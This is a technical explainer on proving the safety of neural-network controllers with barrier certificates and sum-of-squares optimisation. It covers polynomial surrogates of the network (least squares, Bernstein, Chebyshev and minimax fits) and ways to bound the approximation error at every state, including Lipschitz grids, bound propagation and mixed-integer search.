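# Polynomial approximation of neural controllers with error bounds for sum-of-squares safety proofs

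## What has to be proved, and why does a neural network get in the way?

A neural controller is a neural network trained to control a physical system. It maps the system's state, such as a vehicle's position and speed, to a control input, such as a motor torque. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning or by imitating an existing controller, and neither method guarantees how the controller will behave in states it did not encounter in training. Simulation does not provide that guarantee either, because a system with a continuous state has infinitely many possible trajectories and a test covers only some of them (Prajna, 2005, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*).

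Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that covers all trajectories at once. One well-developed family of such proofs uses sum-of-squares optimisation, which works on polynomials, but a neural network is not a polynomial. The method described here approximates the network with a polynomial, bounds the difference between the two at every relevant state, and then proves safety for every controller within that bound of the polynomial, including the network.

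### Barrier certificates

The state x is a list of n real numbers, and u is the control input. The differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u) describes the physics. Substituting the controller u = k(x) gives the closed loop dx/dt = f(x, k(x)), in which the starting state determines the whole trajectory. The safety problem is stated with three sets: an initial set X₀, where the system may start, an unsafe set Xᵤ, which it must never enter, and a bounded domain D that contains both. The closed loop is safe if no trajectory that starts in X₀ ever reaches Xᵤ while staying in D.

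One could compute the set of all reachable states and check that it does not intersect Xᵤ. This set is hard to compute for nonlinear systems, and methods that step forward in time usually cover only a finite horizon. A barrier certificate avoids this computation by using a function B of the state whose zero level set (the states with B(x) = 0) separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. The standard journal version of the method is in Prajna and Jadbabaie (2007), *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*. Prajna's 2005 thesis already contains the theorem and its proof, but with the opposite sign for B. With B non-negative on the safe side, the theorem is as follows.

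**Theorem.** Let f and k be continuous and B continuously differentiable. Suppose that

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X₀,
- B(x) < 0 for every x in Xᵤ,
- LB(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x, k(x)) > 0 for every x in D with B(x) = 0.

Then the closed loop is safe.

The Lie derivative LB is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. To prove the theorem, suppose that some trajectory x(t) stays in D, starts in X₀ and lies in Xᵤ at time T. Let b(t) = B(x(t)). Since b(0) ≥ 0 and b(T) < 0, there is a last moment s before T with b(s) = 0, and b is negative from just after s until T. So b cannot have a positive derivative at s. But that derivative is LB at x(s), a state in D with B = 0, where the theorem assumes LB > 0. So no such trajectory exists.

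The argument holds for any T, so the guarantee has no time limit, and it doesn't require solving the differential equation. The last step relies on the strict inequality, and a version that assumes only LB ≥ 0 on the zero level set needs further conditions.

A system with one state illustrates the theorem. Let dx/dt = u, with the controller u = k(x) = −tanh(x), a network with a single neuron. Take D = [−2, 2], X₀ = [−½, ½] and Xᵤ = [3/2, 2]. The function B(x) = 1 − x² is at least ¾ on X₀ and at most −5/4 on Xᵤ. Its Lie derivative is −2x · (−tanh x) = 2x tanh x. B is zero only at x = 1 and x = −1, where the Lie derivative equals 2 tanh 1, about 1.52. Because this is positive, the closed loop is safe.

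The proof no longer covers a trajectory once it leaves D, even if it later re-enters through another side. In the example, B ≥ 0 holds exactly on [−1, 1], which lies strictly inside D, so a trajectory that cannot leave this interval cannot leave D either. If the set where B ≥ 0 touches the edge of D, the proof needs a separate argument that trajectories stay in D.

Prajna also proves a converse, that every safe system has a barrier certificate under some technical conditions. The certificate may not be a polynomial, or may be one of high degree, so failing to find one of degree 4 does not show that the system is unsafe.

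### Sums of squares

In the example, the zero level set consists of two points, and a hand calculation is enough. With two states it is typically a curve, and with seven a six-dimensional surface. B is also unknown at the start.

Suppose for now that f, k and B are polynomials and that polynomial inequalities describe the three sets. Each condition of the theorem then takes the form "this polynomial is non-negative (or positive) on that set". Deciding this exactly is NP-hard even for degree 4, so no known algorithm handles large cases in reasonable time. Sum-of-squares methods therefore use a stronger property that a computer can check quickly. A polynomial is a sum of squares, or SOS, if it equals q₁(x)² + … + qₘ(x)² for some polynomials q₁, …, qₘ. Such a polynomial is never negative.

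Parrilo, in *Semidefinite programming relaxations for semialgebraic problems*, builds on the fact that finding such squares is a convex optimisation problem. Let z(x) be the list of all monomials (products of powers of the variables) up to half the degree of a polynomial q. Then q is SOS exactly when

q(x) = z(x)ᵀ Q z(x)

for some symmetric matrix Q that is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Q is a Gram matrix of q. Factoring it as Q = LLᵀ gives the squares, because q(x) is then the sum of the squared entries of Lᵀz(x).

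A tutorial for the optimisation package JuMP, JuMP's *Sum-of-Squares Programming*, works this out for the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 5, 2) and (0, 2, 1). Its quadratic form is v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + 5v₂² + 4v₂v₃ + v₃², which equals (v₁ + v₂)² + (2v₂ + v₃)². Putting the monomials 1, x and x² in place of v₁, v₂ and v₃ gives a polynomial of degree 4:

1 + 2x + 5x² + 4x³ + x⁴ = (1 + x)² + (2x + x²)².

The Gram matrix of this polynomial is not unique. The term in x² can come from x · x or from 1 · x², so the coefficient 5 can be split between the centre of the matrix and its top-right and bottom-left corners. For every number t, the matrix with rows (1, 1, t), (1, 5 − 2t, 2) and (t, 2, 1) represents the same polynomial. Its determinant is t(1 − 2t)(2 − t), and it is positive semidefinite exactly when 0 ≤ t ≤ ½. At t = 1 the determinant is −1, so that matrix does not show that the polynomial is a sum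 of squares.

Finding a suitable t is a very small semidefinite program, which is a search for positive semidefinite matrices whose entries satisfy linear equations. The suitable values of t form a convex set, in this case an interval. Lecture notes for MIT's *Nonlinear Optimization* (2025) describe semidefinite programs as efficiently solvable under strict feasibility. In the example, strict feasibility means that some matrix Q satisfying the equations has vᵀQv > 0 for every non-zero v. Any t strictly between 0 and ½ gives such a Q.

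Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares. Motzkin published the first explicit example, x₁⁴x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ + 1 − 3x₁²x₂², in 1967. Hilbert had shown in 1888 that every non-negative polynomial is a sum of squares in only three cases, which the JuMP documentation lists as polynomials in one variable, quadratic polynomials, and polynomials of degree 4 in two variables. Outside these cases, an SOS search can miss a valid barrier certificate, but it cannot accept an invalid one, apart from rounding errors in the solver.

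### Multipliers and the search for B

An SOS polynomial is non-negative everywhere, but the theorem needs its inequalities only on particular sets. Multipliers supply the restriction. Let K be the set where the polynomials g₁, …, gₘ are all non-negative. If

q = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ

with every σᵢ SOS, then q ≥ 0 on K, since every term on the right is non-negative there. The polynomial 1 − x, for example, is negative for all x > 1, yet the identity 1 − x = ½(1 − x)² + ½(1 − x²) proves it non-negative on [−1, 1].

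In *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2023) separate this easy direction from the harder question of whether suitable multipliers always exist. For bounded sets, Putinar's theorem guarantees that they do, provided that q is strictly positive on K and the description of K includes (or implies in the same SOS form) a bound N − |x|² ≥ 0. The theorem gives no useful limit on the degree of the multipliers, so a search with a fixed degree can still fail.

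Putinar's theorem fails without strict positivity. For example, x is nonnegative on the interval [0, 1], which can be described by x³ ≥ 0 and 1 − x² ≥ 0, but it cannot be written as x = σ₀ + σ₁x³ + σ₂(1 − x²) with SOS polynomials σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂. At x = 0 the identity becomes 0 = σ₀(0) + σ₂(0), so σ₀ and σ₂ both vanish there. An SOS polynomial that vanishes at 0 is divisible by x², so the right-hand side has no linear term and cannot equal x. The theorem does guarantee that multipliers exist for x + 0.001, which is strictly positive on the interval.

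Now let gᵢ ≥ 0 describe X₀, qⱼ ≥ 0 describe Xᵤ and hₗ ≥ 0 describe D. With small positive constants δ₁ and δ₂ for the strict inequalities, the theorem holds if these three polynomials are SOS:

- B − Σ σᵢgᵢ
- −B − δ₁ − Σ κⱼqⱼ
- LB − λB − δ₂ − Σ φₗhₗ

The multipliers σᵢ, κⱼ and φₗ must be SOS. The polynomial λ may take either sign, because the theorem constrains LB only where B = 0, and λB vanishes there.

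With B = 1 − x² and the linear controller u = −x/2 in place of the neuron from the earlier example, LB = x². For the condition on X₀, g = ¼ − x² and the multiplier 1 give the constant ¾. For Xᵤ, q = x − 3/2, the multiplier 3 and δ₁ = 1 give (x − 3/2)² + ¼. For the Lie condition, λ = −½ and δ₂ = ½ give ½x², with no need for a multiplier on D. All three results are visibly sums of squares, and together they prove safety.

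λ must be negative if the system has an equilibrium, a state where it stands still, at which B is positive. LB is zero at an equilibrium, so the Lie condition can hold there only if λB ≤ −δ₂. Most controllers that bring a system to rest create such an equilibrium inside the safe region, and λ = 0 would then fail. A negative λ lets B decrease while the state is well inside the safe region, but not at its edge.

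The unknowns are the coefficients of B and the Gram matrices of all the SOS polynomials. If λ is fixed in advance, matching the coefficients of each monomial gives linear equations in these unknowns, so the search for B is a single semidefinite program, which software such as SOSTOOLS sets up automatically. If λ is also unknown, its coefficients multiply those of B, so the problem is bilinear and no longer convex.

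### Where the network breaks the recipe

The conditions on X₀ and Xᵤ contain only B, so they carry over to a neural controller unchanged. The Lie condition causes the difficulty because LB = ∇B(x) · f(x, k(x)) contains the network. For the single neuron, LB was 2x tanh x.

The function tanh is not a polynomial, because it levels off at 1 and −1 while every non-constant polynomial grows without limit. ReLU, the other common activation function, outputs max(0, z), which has a corner at zero, and no polynomial has a corner. Adding and nesting hundreds of these functions does not produce a polynomial except by coincidence. LB therefore has no finite list of coefficients to compare with those of z(x)ᵀQz(x), and the semidefinite program cannot be written down.

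Prajna's thesis, which is not about neural networks, gives two ways to handle non-polynomial systems. One is to introduce new variables that make the system polynomial. For dx/dt = eˣ, setting y = eˣ gives dy/dt = y², with the constraint y ≥ 0. This also works for tanh, but in a network it adds roughly one variable per neuron. The other way, which adds no state variables, is to approximate the non-polynomial part by a polynomial and cover the approximation error with an uncertain term in the model. For a controller k(x), this means using a polynomial surrogate p(x) with an error bound μ such that |k(x) − p(x)| ≤ μ at every state in the domain.

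### What degree costs

A more accurate surrogate usually needs a higher degree, which makes the Gram matrix in the SOS proof larger. Suppose that B has degree 4 and that the input enters the dynamics through a constant matrix G, so that f(x, u) = f₀(x) + Gu, with f₀ of degree at most 3. The gradient of B has degree 3. If p also has degree 3, then LB has degree 6, and its Gram matrix needs a row and a column for each of the C(n + 3, 3) monomials of degree up to 3, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If p has degree 8, then LB has degree 11. An SOS polynomial has even degree, so the degree rounds up to 12, and the Gram matrix has C(n + 6, 6) rows and columns.

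The table gives both sizes, along with the number of linear equations that come from comparing coefficients.

| States n | Gram matrix side, p of degree 3 | Equations | Gram matrix side, p of degree 8 | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 28 | 28 | 91 |
| 7 | 120 | 1,716 | 1,716 | 50,388 |
| 12 | 455 | 18,564 | 18,564 | 2,704,156 |

(Two columns agree because both count the monomials of degree up to 6.)

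The degree of p hardly matters with two states, but with twelve it decides whether the problem can be solved. Standard interior-point solvers build a linear system with one row and one column per equation, and for SOS problems that system is usually dense. Storing it in double precision for 12 states takes about 2.8 gigabytes if p has degree 3 and about 58 terabytes if p has degree 8. Solvers that exploit sparsity or symmetry can need less memory, but they would have to reduce the 58 terabytes by a large factor. These figures also leave out the approximation error, which adds one variable to the Lie condition for each control input.

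Prajna stresses that for fixed degrees the computation time grows only polynomially with the number of states, and in 2005 cited a successful application to a NASA life-support model with ten continuous states and six operating modes. The growth is indeed polynomial, but the exponent can be large. The side length of the Gram matrix grows like n³ in one case above and like n⁶ in the other. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) still listed poor scaling to higher dimensions, along with the restriction to polynomial systems, as the main reason researchers had turned to neural-network certificates.

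### From the network to the proof and back

The method first chooses a polynomial p that is close to k on the domain D and has a degree low enough for the solver. It then finds a bound μ on the error that holds at every state of D, not only at sampled ones. The next step is to replace the controller with p(x) + ε, where ε may take any value in [−μ, μ], and search for a barrier certificate B whose Lie derivative is positive on the zero level set for all of these values. At each state, k(x) equals p(x) + ε for some ε in the interval, so the Lie derivative is also positive for the network, and the theorem applies to the closed loop with k itself. For the single neuron, p(x) = −x/2 differs from −tanh(x) by less than μ = 0.27 on [−2, 2]. With B = 1 − x², the Lie derivative becomes x² − 2xε, which is at least 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 at x = ±1, compared with 1.52 for the network itself.

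## Which polynomial should stand in for the network, and of what degree?

Weierstrass's theorem guarantees that a polynomial can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set to within any positive error, but it puts no limit on the polynomial's degree. Several standard methods can build the surrogate p, and they place different requirements on the network.

### Least squares on sampled states

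Least squares needs only the network's outputs at a list of sample states x₁, …, x_N. For a chosen total degree τ, p is a linear combination of all C(n + τ, τ) monomials whose exponents sum to at most τ. Solving a linear system then gives the coefficients that minimise the average of (k(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ))². *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for Bayesian networks, whose weights are random, by fitting p to the ordinary network that has the mean weights. Its polynomials have degree 2 or 3, and its systems have up to seven states. A quadratic in seven states has 36 coefficients.

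The fit does not give an error bound, because the largest error at the samples is only a lower bound on μ. Zeng and colleagues therefore need a separate check that covers the states between samples.

The accuracy of the fit depends on the choice of samples. A grid covers the domain evenly, but ten points per axis means ten million points for seven state variables. Zeng and colleagues instead sample states along trajectories of the closed loop. This avoids the exponential growth in points and makes the fit most accurate in the regions the system visits most often, but the error may be large where no trajectory goes, and μ has to cover that error too.

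The effect can be large even for the single neuron k(x) = −tanh(x) on D = [−2, 2]. A straight line through the origin, fitted to evenly spread samples, has slope −0.61 and a largest error of 0.26. Trajectories that start in X₀ = [−½, ½] never leave that interval, so a line fitted to them has a slope between −0.92 and −1, and its error at x = 2 is between 0.88 and 1.04. With B = 1 − x², the guaranteed lower bound on the Lie derivative at x = ±1 is then at most 0.08, and the proof fails if the slope is steeper than −0.964. The line with the smallest possible largest error, about 0.20, has slope −0.58 and gives a lower bound of 0.76. Starting the sampled trajectories from points throughout D removes much of the problem.

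### Bernstein polynomials

A Bernstein polynomial requires no fitting, because its coefficients are outputs of the network. After rescaling the domain to the unit box [0, 1]ⁿ, one chooses a degree dⱼ for each variable and sets

p(x) = Σ k(c₁/d₁, …, cₙ/dₙ) · Πⱼ C(dⱼ, cⱼ) xⱼ^cⱼ (1 − xⱼ)^(dⱼ − cⱼ),

where the sum runs over all grid points, with each cⱼ going from 0 to dⱼ. The products are non-negative and add up to 1. So p(x) is a weighted average of the network's values on the grid, and it never leaves the range of those values.

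The method converges slowly because its weights are binomial probabilities. In one variable, *Non-uniform non-asymptotical sharp estimate for the rate of convergence* (2015) describes p(x) as the expected value of the function at the random point m/d, where m counts the successes in d trials with success probability x. That point typically lies about √(x(1 − x)/d) from x, so the polynomial averages the function over a distance that shrinks only like 1/√d. At a ReLU kink in the middle of [−1, 1], the error is about 0.40/√d, so reducing it to 0.01 requires a degree of about 1,600.

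*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) uses Bernstein polynomials because they require only that the network be Lipschitz continuous. Networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations meet this condition, including networks that mix them. The construction also gives an error bound in terms of the Lipschitz constant and the polynomial's degrees, though the bound is usually loose.

### Taylor expansion and minimax fitting

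A Taylor expansion of degree d matches the network's value and its derivatives up to order d at one point. This requires a differentiable network, so Huang and colleagues rule it out for ReLU. They also object that it has no theoretical error bound. That objection seems too strong for smooth networks, since Taylor's theorem bounds the remainder. However, the bound depends on the derivatives of order d + 1 over the whole domain, which are hard to bound in a deep network.

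Minimax fitting minimises the largest error, which is the quantity the proof uses. In one variable, the best polynomial of degree d is the one whose error reaches its maximum size at d + 2 or more points, with alternating signs. The Remez algorithm searches for it by adjusting those points. Interpolation at the Chebyshev points cos(jπ/d), which crowd towards the ends of the interval, comes close to the optimum without any search. Both methods need only values of the network, but neither gives a usable error bound, because the error formulas require the network's derivatives or its behaviour at complex inputs. In several variables, the alternation rule no longer identifies a single best polynomial, but one can still minimise the largest error over a set of samples with a linear program and check the result afterwards.

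For tanh on [−1, 1], the cubics from these methods compare as follows.

| Construction | Cubic | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor at 0 | x − 0.333x³ | 0.095 |
| Bernstein, degree 3 | 0.812x − 0.051x³ | 0.062 |
| Least squares, even samples | 0.980x − 0.227x³ | 0.009 |
| Interpolation at Chebyshev points | 0.978x − 0.217x³ | 0.008 |
| Near-minimax | 0.976x − 0.219x³ | 0.005 |

All five take the solver the same amount of computation, yet the Taylor error is about twenty times the near-minimax one. The Taylor cubic is very accurate near 0, and its error is concentrated at the ends of the interval. On the wider interval [−2, 2], its error at the ends grows to 1.63, and raising the degree to 5 increases it to 2.64. The Taylor series of tanh converges only for |x| < π/2, because tanh has poles at ±iπ/2.

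### How fast the error falls with degree

Those two points also determine how fast the best possible error falls as the degree rises. For a function that extends smoothly to complex inputs, the best error of degree d on [−1, 1] falls roughly like ρ⁻ᵈ. Here ρ is the sum of the two semi-axes of the function's largest Bernstein ellipse, the largest ellipse with foci −1 and 1 inside which the extension has no singularity. For tanh this ellipse passes through ±iπ/2, which gives ρ = π/2 + √(1 + π²/4), about 3.43. Raising the degree by two therefore divides the error by about 12, and degree 5 already reaches 0.0004.

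The rate depends on how sharply the neuron responds. The nearest singularities of tanh(wx) are at ±iπ/(2w), so they are closer to the interval when w is large. With w = 1, dividing the error by ten takes about two more degrees. With w = 10, ρ is only 1.17 and it takes about fifteen. Widening the domain has the same effect as raising the weight, since tanh(x) on [−10, 10] is tanh(10t) on [−1, 1] when rescaled.

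ReLU has no such ellipse because of its kink. Since max(0, x) = (x + |x|)/2 and a polynomial reproduces x/2 exactly, the best error for ReLU is half the best error for |x|. Bernstein proved early in the twentieth century that d times the best degree-d error for |x| on [−1, 1] tends to a constant, which Stahl's *Best uniform rational approximation of x^α on [0,1]* gives as 0.28016…. The best error is therefore about 0.280/d for |x| and 0.140/d for ReLU. An error of 0.01 takes about degree 14 for ReLU, and 0.001 takes about degree 140. For tanh, degrees 3 and 5 are enough for the same two targets.

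Interpolation at Chebyshev points keeps the 1/d rate but has a weaker error bound. The lecture notes *Chebyshev approximation* plot an interpolation error that falls with slope −1 on logarithmic axes, together with the bound 8/(π(d − 1)). For |x|, that bound is about nine times the best possible error.

These figures are for a kink where the slope changes by 1. A change of 0.1 gives a tenth of the error, which helps explain why quadratics and cubics can approximate trained ReLU controllers. Zeng and colleagues used them for networks with 16 ReLU units. If the network has one strong kink, as in a controller that switches abruptly, no computationally practical degree will approximate it closely.

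Rational functions, quotients of two polynomials, approximate kinks far better than polynomials do. Stahl shows that their smallest error for |x| at degree d behaves like 8·exp(−π√d), which at degree 14 is about 0.00006, against 0.02 for a polynomial. A sum-of-squares proof could use a quotient p/q, with q positive on the domain, by multiplying the Lie condition by q. This raises the degree of the terms without a quotient by the degree of q, and the larger problem offsets part of the gain.

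### Several states

The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of states n, and the degree needed for a given accuracy can grow too. Trefethen (2016), in *Multivariate polynomial approximation in the hypercube*, shows that in the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, polynomials of a given total degree resolve detail √n times more finely along an axis than along a diagonal.

A single neuron tanh(w · x), with a weight vector w of length 1, shows the effect. If w points along an axis, the input to tanh ranges over [−1, 1], and the best cubic has an error of 0.0045. If w points along the main diagonal, the input ranges over [−√n, √n]. Any polynomial in x of total degree d, restricted to that diagonal, is a one-variable polynomial of degree at most d, so its error is at least that of the best one-variable fit on the longer interval. For seven states, the interval is [−2.65, 2.65], and the best cubic has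 an error of about 0.088, roughly twenty times as large. Bringing the error back below 0.0045 takes degree 9, which raises the number of coefficients from 120 to 11,440. A ReLU with the same weights needs about degree 37 for an error of 0.01, which means 38 million coefficients.

Other ways of counting degree spread the accuracy more evenly. The maximum degree limits each exponent separately, as in Bernstein polynomials. A polynomial of degree 3 in each of seven variables has 16,384 coefficients and a total degree of 21. Huang and colleagues list growth with the input dimension as a weakness of their method. The Euclidean degree limits the square root of the sum of the squared exponents, and Trefethen proves that it determines the geometric rate of convergence for analytic functions in the cube.

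Later work mostly supports using Euclidean degree. *Multivariate Polynomial Regression of Euclidean Degree Extends the Stability for Fast Approximations* (2022) finds that Euclidean degree best resists the instability of high-degree fits, in which the polynomial swings wildly between samples. *Multivariate Newton Interpolation in Downward Closed Spaces* (2025) calls total and maximum degree suboptimal where errors fall exponentially, but reports that errors do not always fall as fast with Euclidean degree as with maximum degree.

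Limiting the Euclidean degree helps a barrier proof less than it seems to, because a standard sum-of-squares program grows with the total degree. For example, the monomial x₁²x₂²x₃²x₄² has Euclidean degree 4 but total degree 8. The usual practice of fixing a total degree of 2 or 3 and accepting a larger error bound μ is therefore reasonable when the safety margin allows it, even though it is a poor choice by the standards of approximation theory.

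### One polynomial or one per cell

An alternative to raising the degree is to split the domain into cells and fit a separate polynomial on each. If the cells are small, halving their width divides the error of a cubic fit to a smooth network by about 16. A ReLU network is exactly affine on every cell where no neuron switches between zero and positive output, so a polynomial of degree 1 fits it there without error. On a cell that a kink crosses, the error shrinks only in proportion to the width.

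Huang and colleagues sampled controllers on a square of side 0.2 and found Bernstein errors of the order of 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network and 10⁻⁴ for the tanh and sigmoid networks. The ReLU error is at the level of rounding error, presumably because no neuron switches inside that square. With degrees of 1 to 3 in each variable, their method verified 16 of 24 controllers for systems with two to four states. They attributed the failures mainly to relatively large approximation errors.

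Their method follows the set of reachable states forward over a fixed number of control steps and fits a new polynomial at each step, so it needs only one small box at a time. The search for a barrier certificate has to cover all of D at once. If D is partitioned, B stays the same for all cells, but each cell needs its own Lie condition, with its own polynomial and error bound. The polynomials don't have to agree where cells meet, because the theorem concerns the network, which is continuous, and each polynomial only has to enclose the network on its own cell.

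Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two states and ten million for seven. All the Lie conditions share the unknown coefficients of B, so the solver must handle all the cells together. Partitioning therefore suits systems with two or three states, or controllers whose sharp changes depend on only one or two variables, since only those axes need to be divided.

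## How can the error be bounded at every state?

A polynomial can agree with the network at every sampled state and still be far from it in between. For example, a network with three ReLU neurons can be zero everywhere except between x = 0.41 and x = 0.49, where it rises to 1 at x = 0.45 and falls back to 0. This network is zero at the grid points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so a fit to those points gives p = 0, with a sampled error of 0 and a true maximum error of 1.

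A trained network is unlikely to contain such a neat spike, but its errors do concentrate in small regions. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict 50 future states of a simple nonlinear system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002 (a typical error of about 0.045). They searched the whole domain for errors above 0.1. The search certified 99.03% of the domain but found 29 counterexamples. A barrier proof needs a bound μ that also holds on the remaining 0.97%.

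### The bound that comes with a Bernstein polynomial

For a Bernstein polynomial, a formula gives a bound before anyone computes the polynomial. It uses a Lipschitz constant of the network, which is a number L such that |k(x) − k(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y in the domain. On the unit box, with degree dⱼ in variable j, the bound as Huang and colleagues state it is

|k(x) − p(x)| ≤ (L/2) · (1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ)^½.

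If the longest side of the domain has length w, the right-hand side is multiplied by w. The formula holds because p(x) is an average of the network's values at random grid points whose root-mean-square distance from x is at most ½(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ)^½, and the network's output changes by at most L times the distance between inputs.

For a network on the unit square with L = 5 and a proof that needs μ = 0.1, using the same degree d in both variables requires 2.5 · √(2/d) ≤ 0.1, so d must be at least 1,250. The polynomial then has about 1.6 million coefficients and a total degree of 2,500, which no sum-of-squares solver can handle. The required degree grows with the square of L/μ, so halving μ raises d to 5,000.

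The Lipschitz bound is often far above the real error. For tanh on [−1, 1] at degree 3, it gives 0.577, while the actual error is 0.062. A formula that uses only L cannot do much better, because |x| also has L = 1 and its error at the kink is about 0.80/√d, close to the 1/√d that the formula gives on this interval. For a smooth function, a bound on the second derivative gives an error estimate that falls like 1/d, which for tanh is 0.128 at degree 3. Huang and colleagues treat the Lipschitz formula as a first indication and compute the bound they use by sampling.

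### A grid of samples and a Lipschitz constant

Samples become a proof once something limits how much the error can change between them. Let M be a Lipschitz constant of the difference k − p. Divide the domain into equal cells and compute the error at the centre of each. Every state lies within half a cell diagonal of some centre, so

μ = (largest error at a centre) + M · (half the cell diagonal)

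is valid at every state. The second term is the allowance for what happens between the samples, and a finer grid makes it as small as desired. This works for any polynomial, however it was obtained, so p can have a low degree.

The number of cells grows quickly with the number of states. If the polynomial in the example is no steeper than the network, it also has Lipschitz constant 5, so M = 10 is safe. An allowance of 0.05 on the unit square then requires cells of side 0.007, or about 20,000 grid points. In n dimensions the grid has about (100√n)ⁿ points, which is 1.6 billion for four states and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for six. At a billion network evaluations per second, covering the grid takes two and a half days for six states and nearly three years for seven.

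In two of Huang and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of μ presumably came from the allowance. For the ReLU controller, with sampled errors of the order of 10⁻¹², the bound for the whole run was 0.009 and the allowance was capped at 0.01. For another controller, the bound was 0.00398 and the cap was 0.004.

They set M = 2L, reasoning that a Bernstein polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant as the function it approximates. That is true in one variable but can fail in several under Euclidean distance. For example, √(x² + y²) has L = 1, but its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable, x + y − 0.59xy, has a slope of 1.41 at the origin along the diagonal. In general, with n states, the polynomial's constant can reach √n · L. A safe choice is M = (1 + √n)L, which makes the allowance about a fifth larger for two states. Another is to use a direct bound on the gradient of p.

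### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

A valid Lipschitz constant must be an upper bound, and the standard way to get one is to bound each layer separately. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, which stretches distances by at most its norm ‖W‖, and then applies the activation function. The slope of ReLU and of tanh never exceeds 1, and that of the sigmoid never exceeds ¼, so a layer has the constant ‖W‖ with ReLU or tanh and ¼‖W‖ with the sigmoid. The product of these constants over all layers is a Lipschitz constant of the network.

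Huang and colleagues reduce this product by first computing, for each layer, an interval that contains every neuron's input over the domain. For example, if the inputs of a tanh layer all lie between 1 and 2, the slope there is at most 0.42, so the layer's constant is multiplied by 0.42. A ReLU neuron whose input is always negative drops out of the calculation.

The product can still be far too large, because it multiplies the layers' largest stretches even when they occur in different directions. A network with two ReLU neurons can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product is 2, while the true constant is 1. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute |x|, but the product rises to 1,024.

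Trained controllers can also have large Lipschitz bounds. Huang and colleagues computed an upper bound of 874.5 on the Lipschitz constant of a five-layer ReLU network that balances a pendulum on a cart, and their error bound became useless by the tenth of 25 control steps. They then trained a three-layer network to imitate the first, penalizing the product of the weight norms, and the Lipschitz bound fell to 14.7. Because the system has four states, the grid then needs about 12 million times fewer points for the same error allowance. The new network is a different controller, so a proof about it does not apply to the original.

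Computing the exact constant is much harder. For a ReLU network, it is the length of the longest gradient among the affine regions, one for each on/off pattern of the neurons. Two states and one hidden layer of 20 neurons give at most 211 regions, which a program can list. With many states and a suitable choice of weights, however, all 2ᴺ patterns of N neurons can occur. Finding the longest gradient is then NP-hard, because it is at least as hard as max-cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

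Estimating the constant from samples, as the steepest slope |k(x) − k(y)|/‖x − y‖ between sampled states, gives only a lower bound, because no such slope can exceed the smallest valid L. For the neuron tanh(100x), the slope between two points 0.1 apart is at most 20, because the output stays between −1 and 1, but the true constant is 100. An allowance based on 20 is five times too small, and the resulting μ may not hold. Sampled gradients also give only a lower bound, and multiplying them by a safety factor still produces a guess.

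Newer methods compute a separate upper bound on the gradient for each cell, so the steepest part of the network does not set the bound everywhere. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds each entry of a network's gradient above and below by linear functions of the state. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of layer matrices. The method works backwards from the last layer and replaces each product of two uncertain entries with linear bounds that hold over the entries' intervals. It accepts any activation function with one-sided derivatives, including ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. The paper uses it to check barrier functions that are themselves networks, but the same bounds on a controller's gradient, combined with bounds on the gradient of p, would give a valid M for each cell.

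### Searching for the worst error

Instead of limiting how fast the error can change, one can treat μ as the answer to an optimisation problem: find the state in D where |k(x) − p(x)| is largest. For ReLU networks, a mixed-integer program can express the network exactly. Suppose that a neuron's input a lies between l < 0 and u > 0. Its output z = max(0, a) is then the only number that satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ u·b, z ≤ a − l(1 − b)

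for some b equal to 0 or 1. With b = 1 the constraints force z = a, and with b = 0 they force z = 0. Each neuron that can switch adds one such binary variable, and everything else is linear.

A solver branches on the two values of each b and discards branches that cannot contain the maximum. It keeps an upper bound on the maximum throughout, so stopping it early still gives a valid μ if one uses this bound rather than the error at the worst state found so far. In the worst case, the running time is exponential in the number of switching neurons. Zeng and colleagues note in their paper on Bayesian networks that verifying even simple properties of a network is NP-complete.

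Dutta and co-workers used mixed-integer programming to compute the output range of ReLU networks. In a 2019 extension, Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan enclosed ReLU controllers in piecewise polynomials with an error bound. Huang and colleagues compared that tool, Sherlock, with their own grid method on six ReLU controllers. Both tools verified all six, Sherlock in 3 to 139 seconds and the grid method in 128 to 7,842 seconds. Huang and colleagues attributed the longer times mainly to the number of samples. Unlike Sherlock, the grid method can also handle tanh and sigmoid activations.

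The polynomial adds another difficulty because a mixed-integer linear program cannot contain x³. Mathiesen and colleagues avoid this by splitting the domain into boxes. They certify that a network stays within a given tolerance of a known smooth function. Their method also applies here, with the polynomial p as the known function and the controller k as the network. The procedure for each box is as follows.

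1. Replace the smooth function by its tangent (its first-order Taylor expansion) at the centre of the box, plus an interval that contains the remainder.
2. If the remainder interval is wider than the tolerance, split the box in two.
3. Otherwise ask a network solver, Marabou, whether any state in the box could violate the tolerance. If there is none, the box is certified.
4. If the solver returns a state, evaluate both functions there. A genuine violation counts as a counterexample. If the linear approximation caused a false alarm, split the box.

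The method splits along the variables that contribute most to the remainder and does not split those in which both functions are linear. Each run gives a yes or no answer for a chosen tolerance, so finding the smallest μ takes several runs. The tolerance can also vary by box, which gives a tighter μ where the fit is good.

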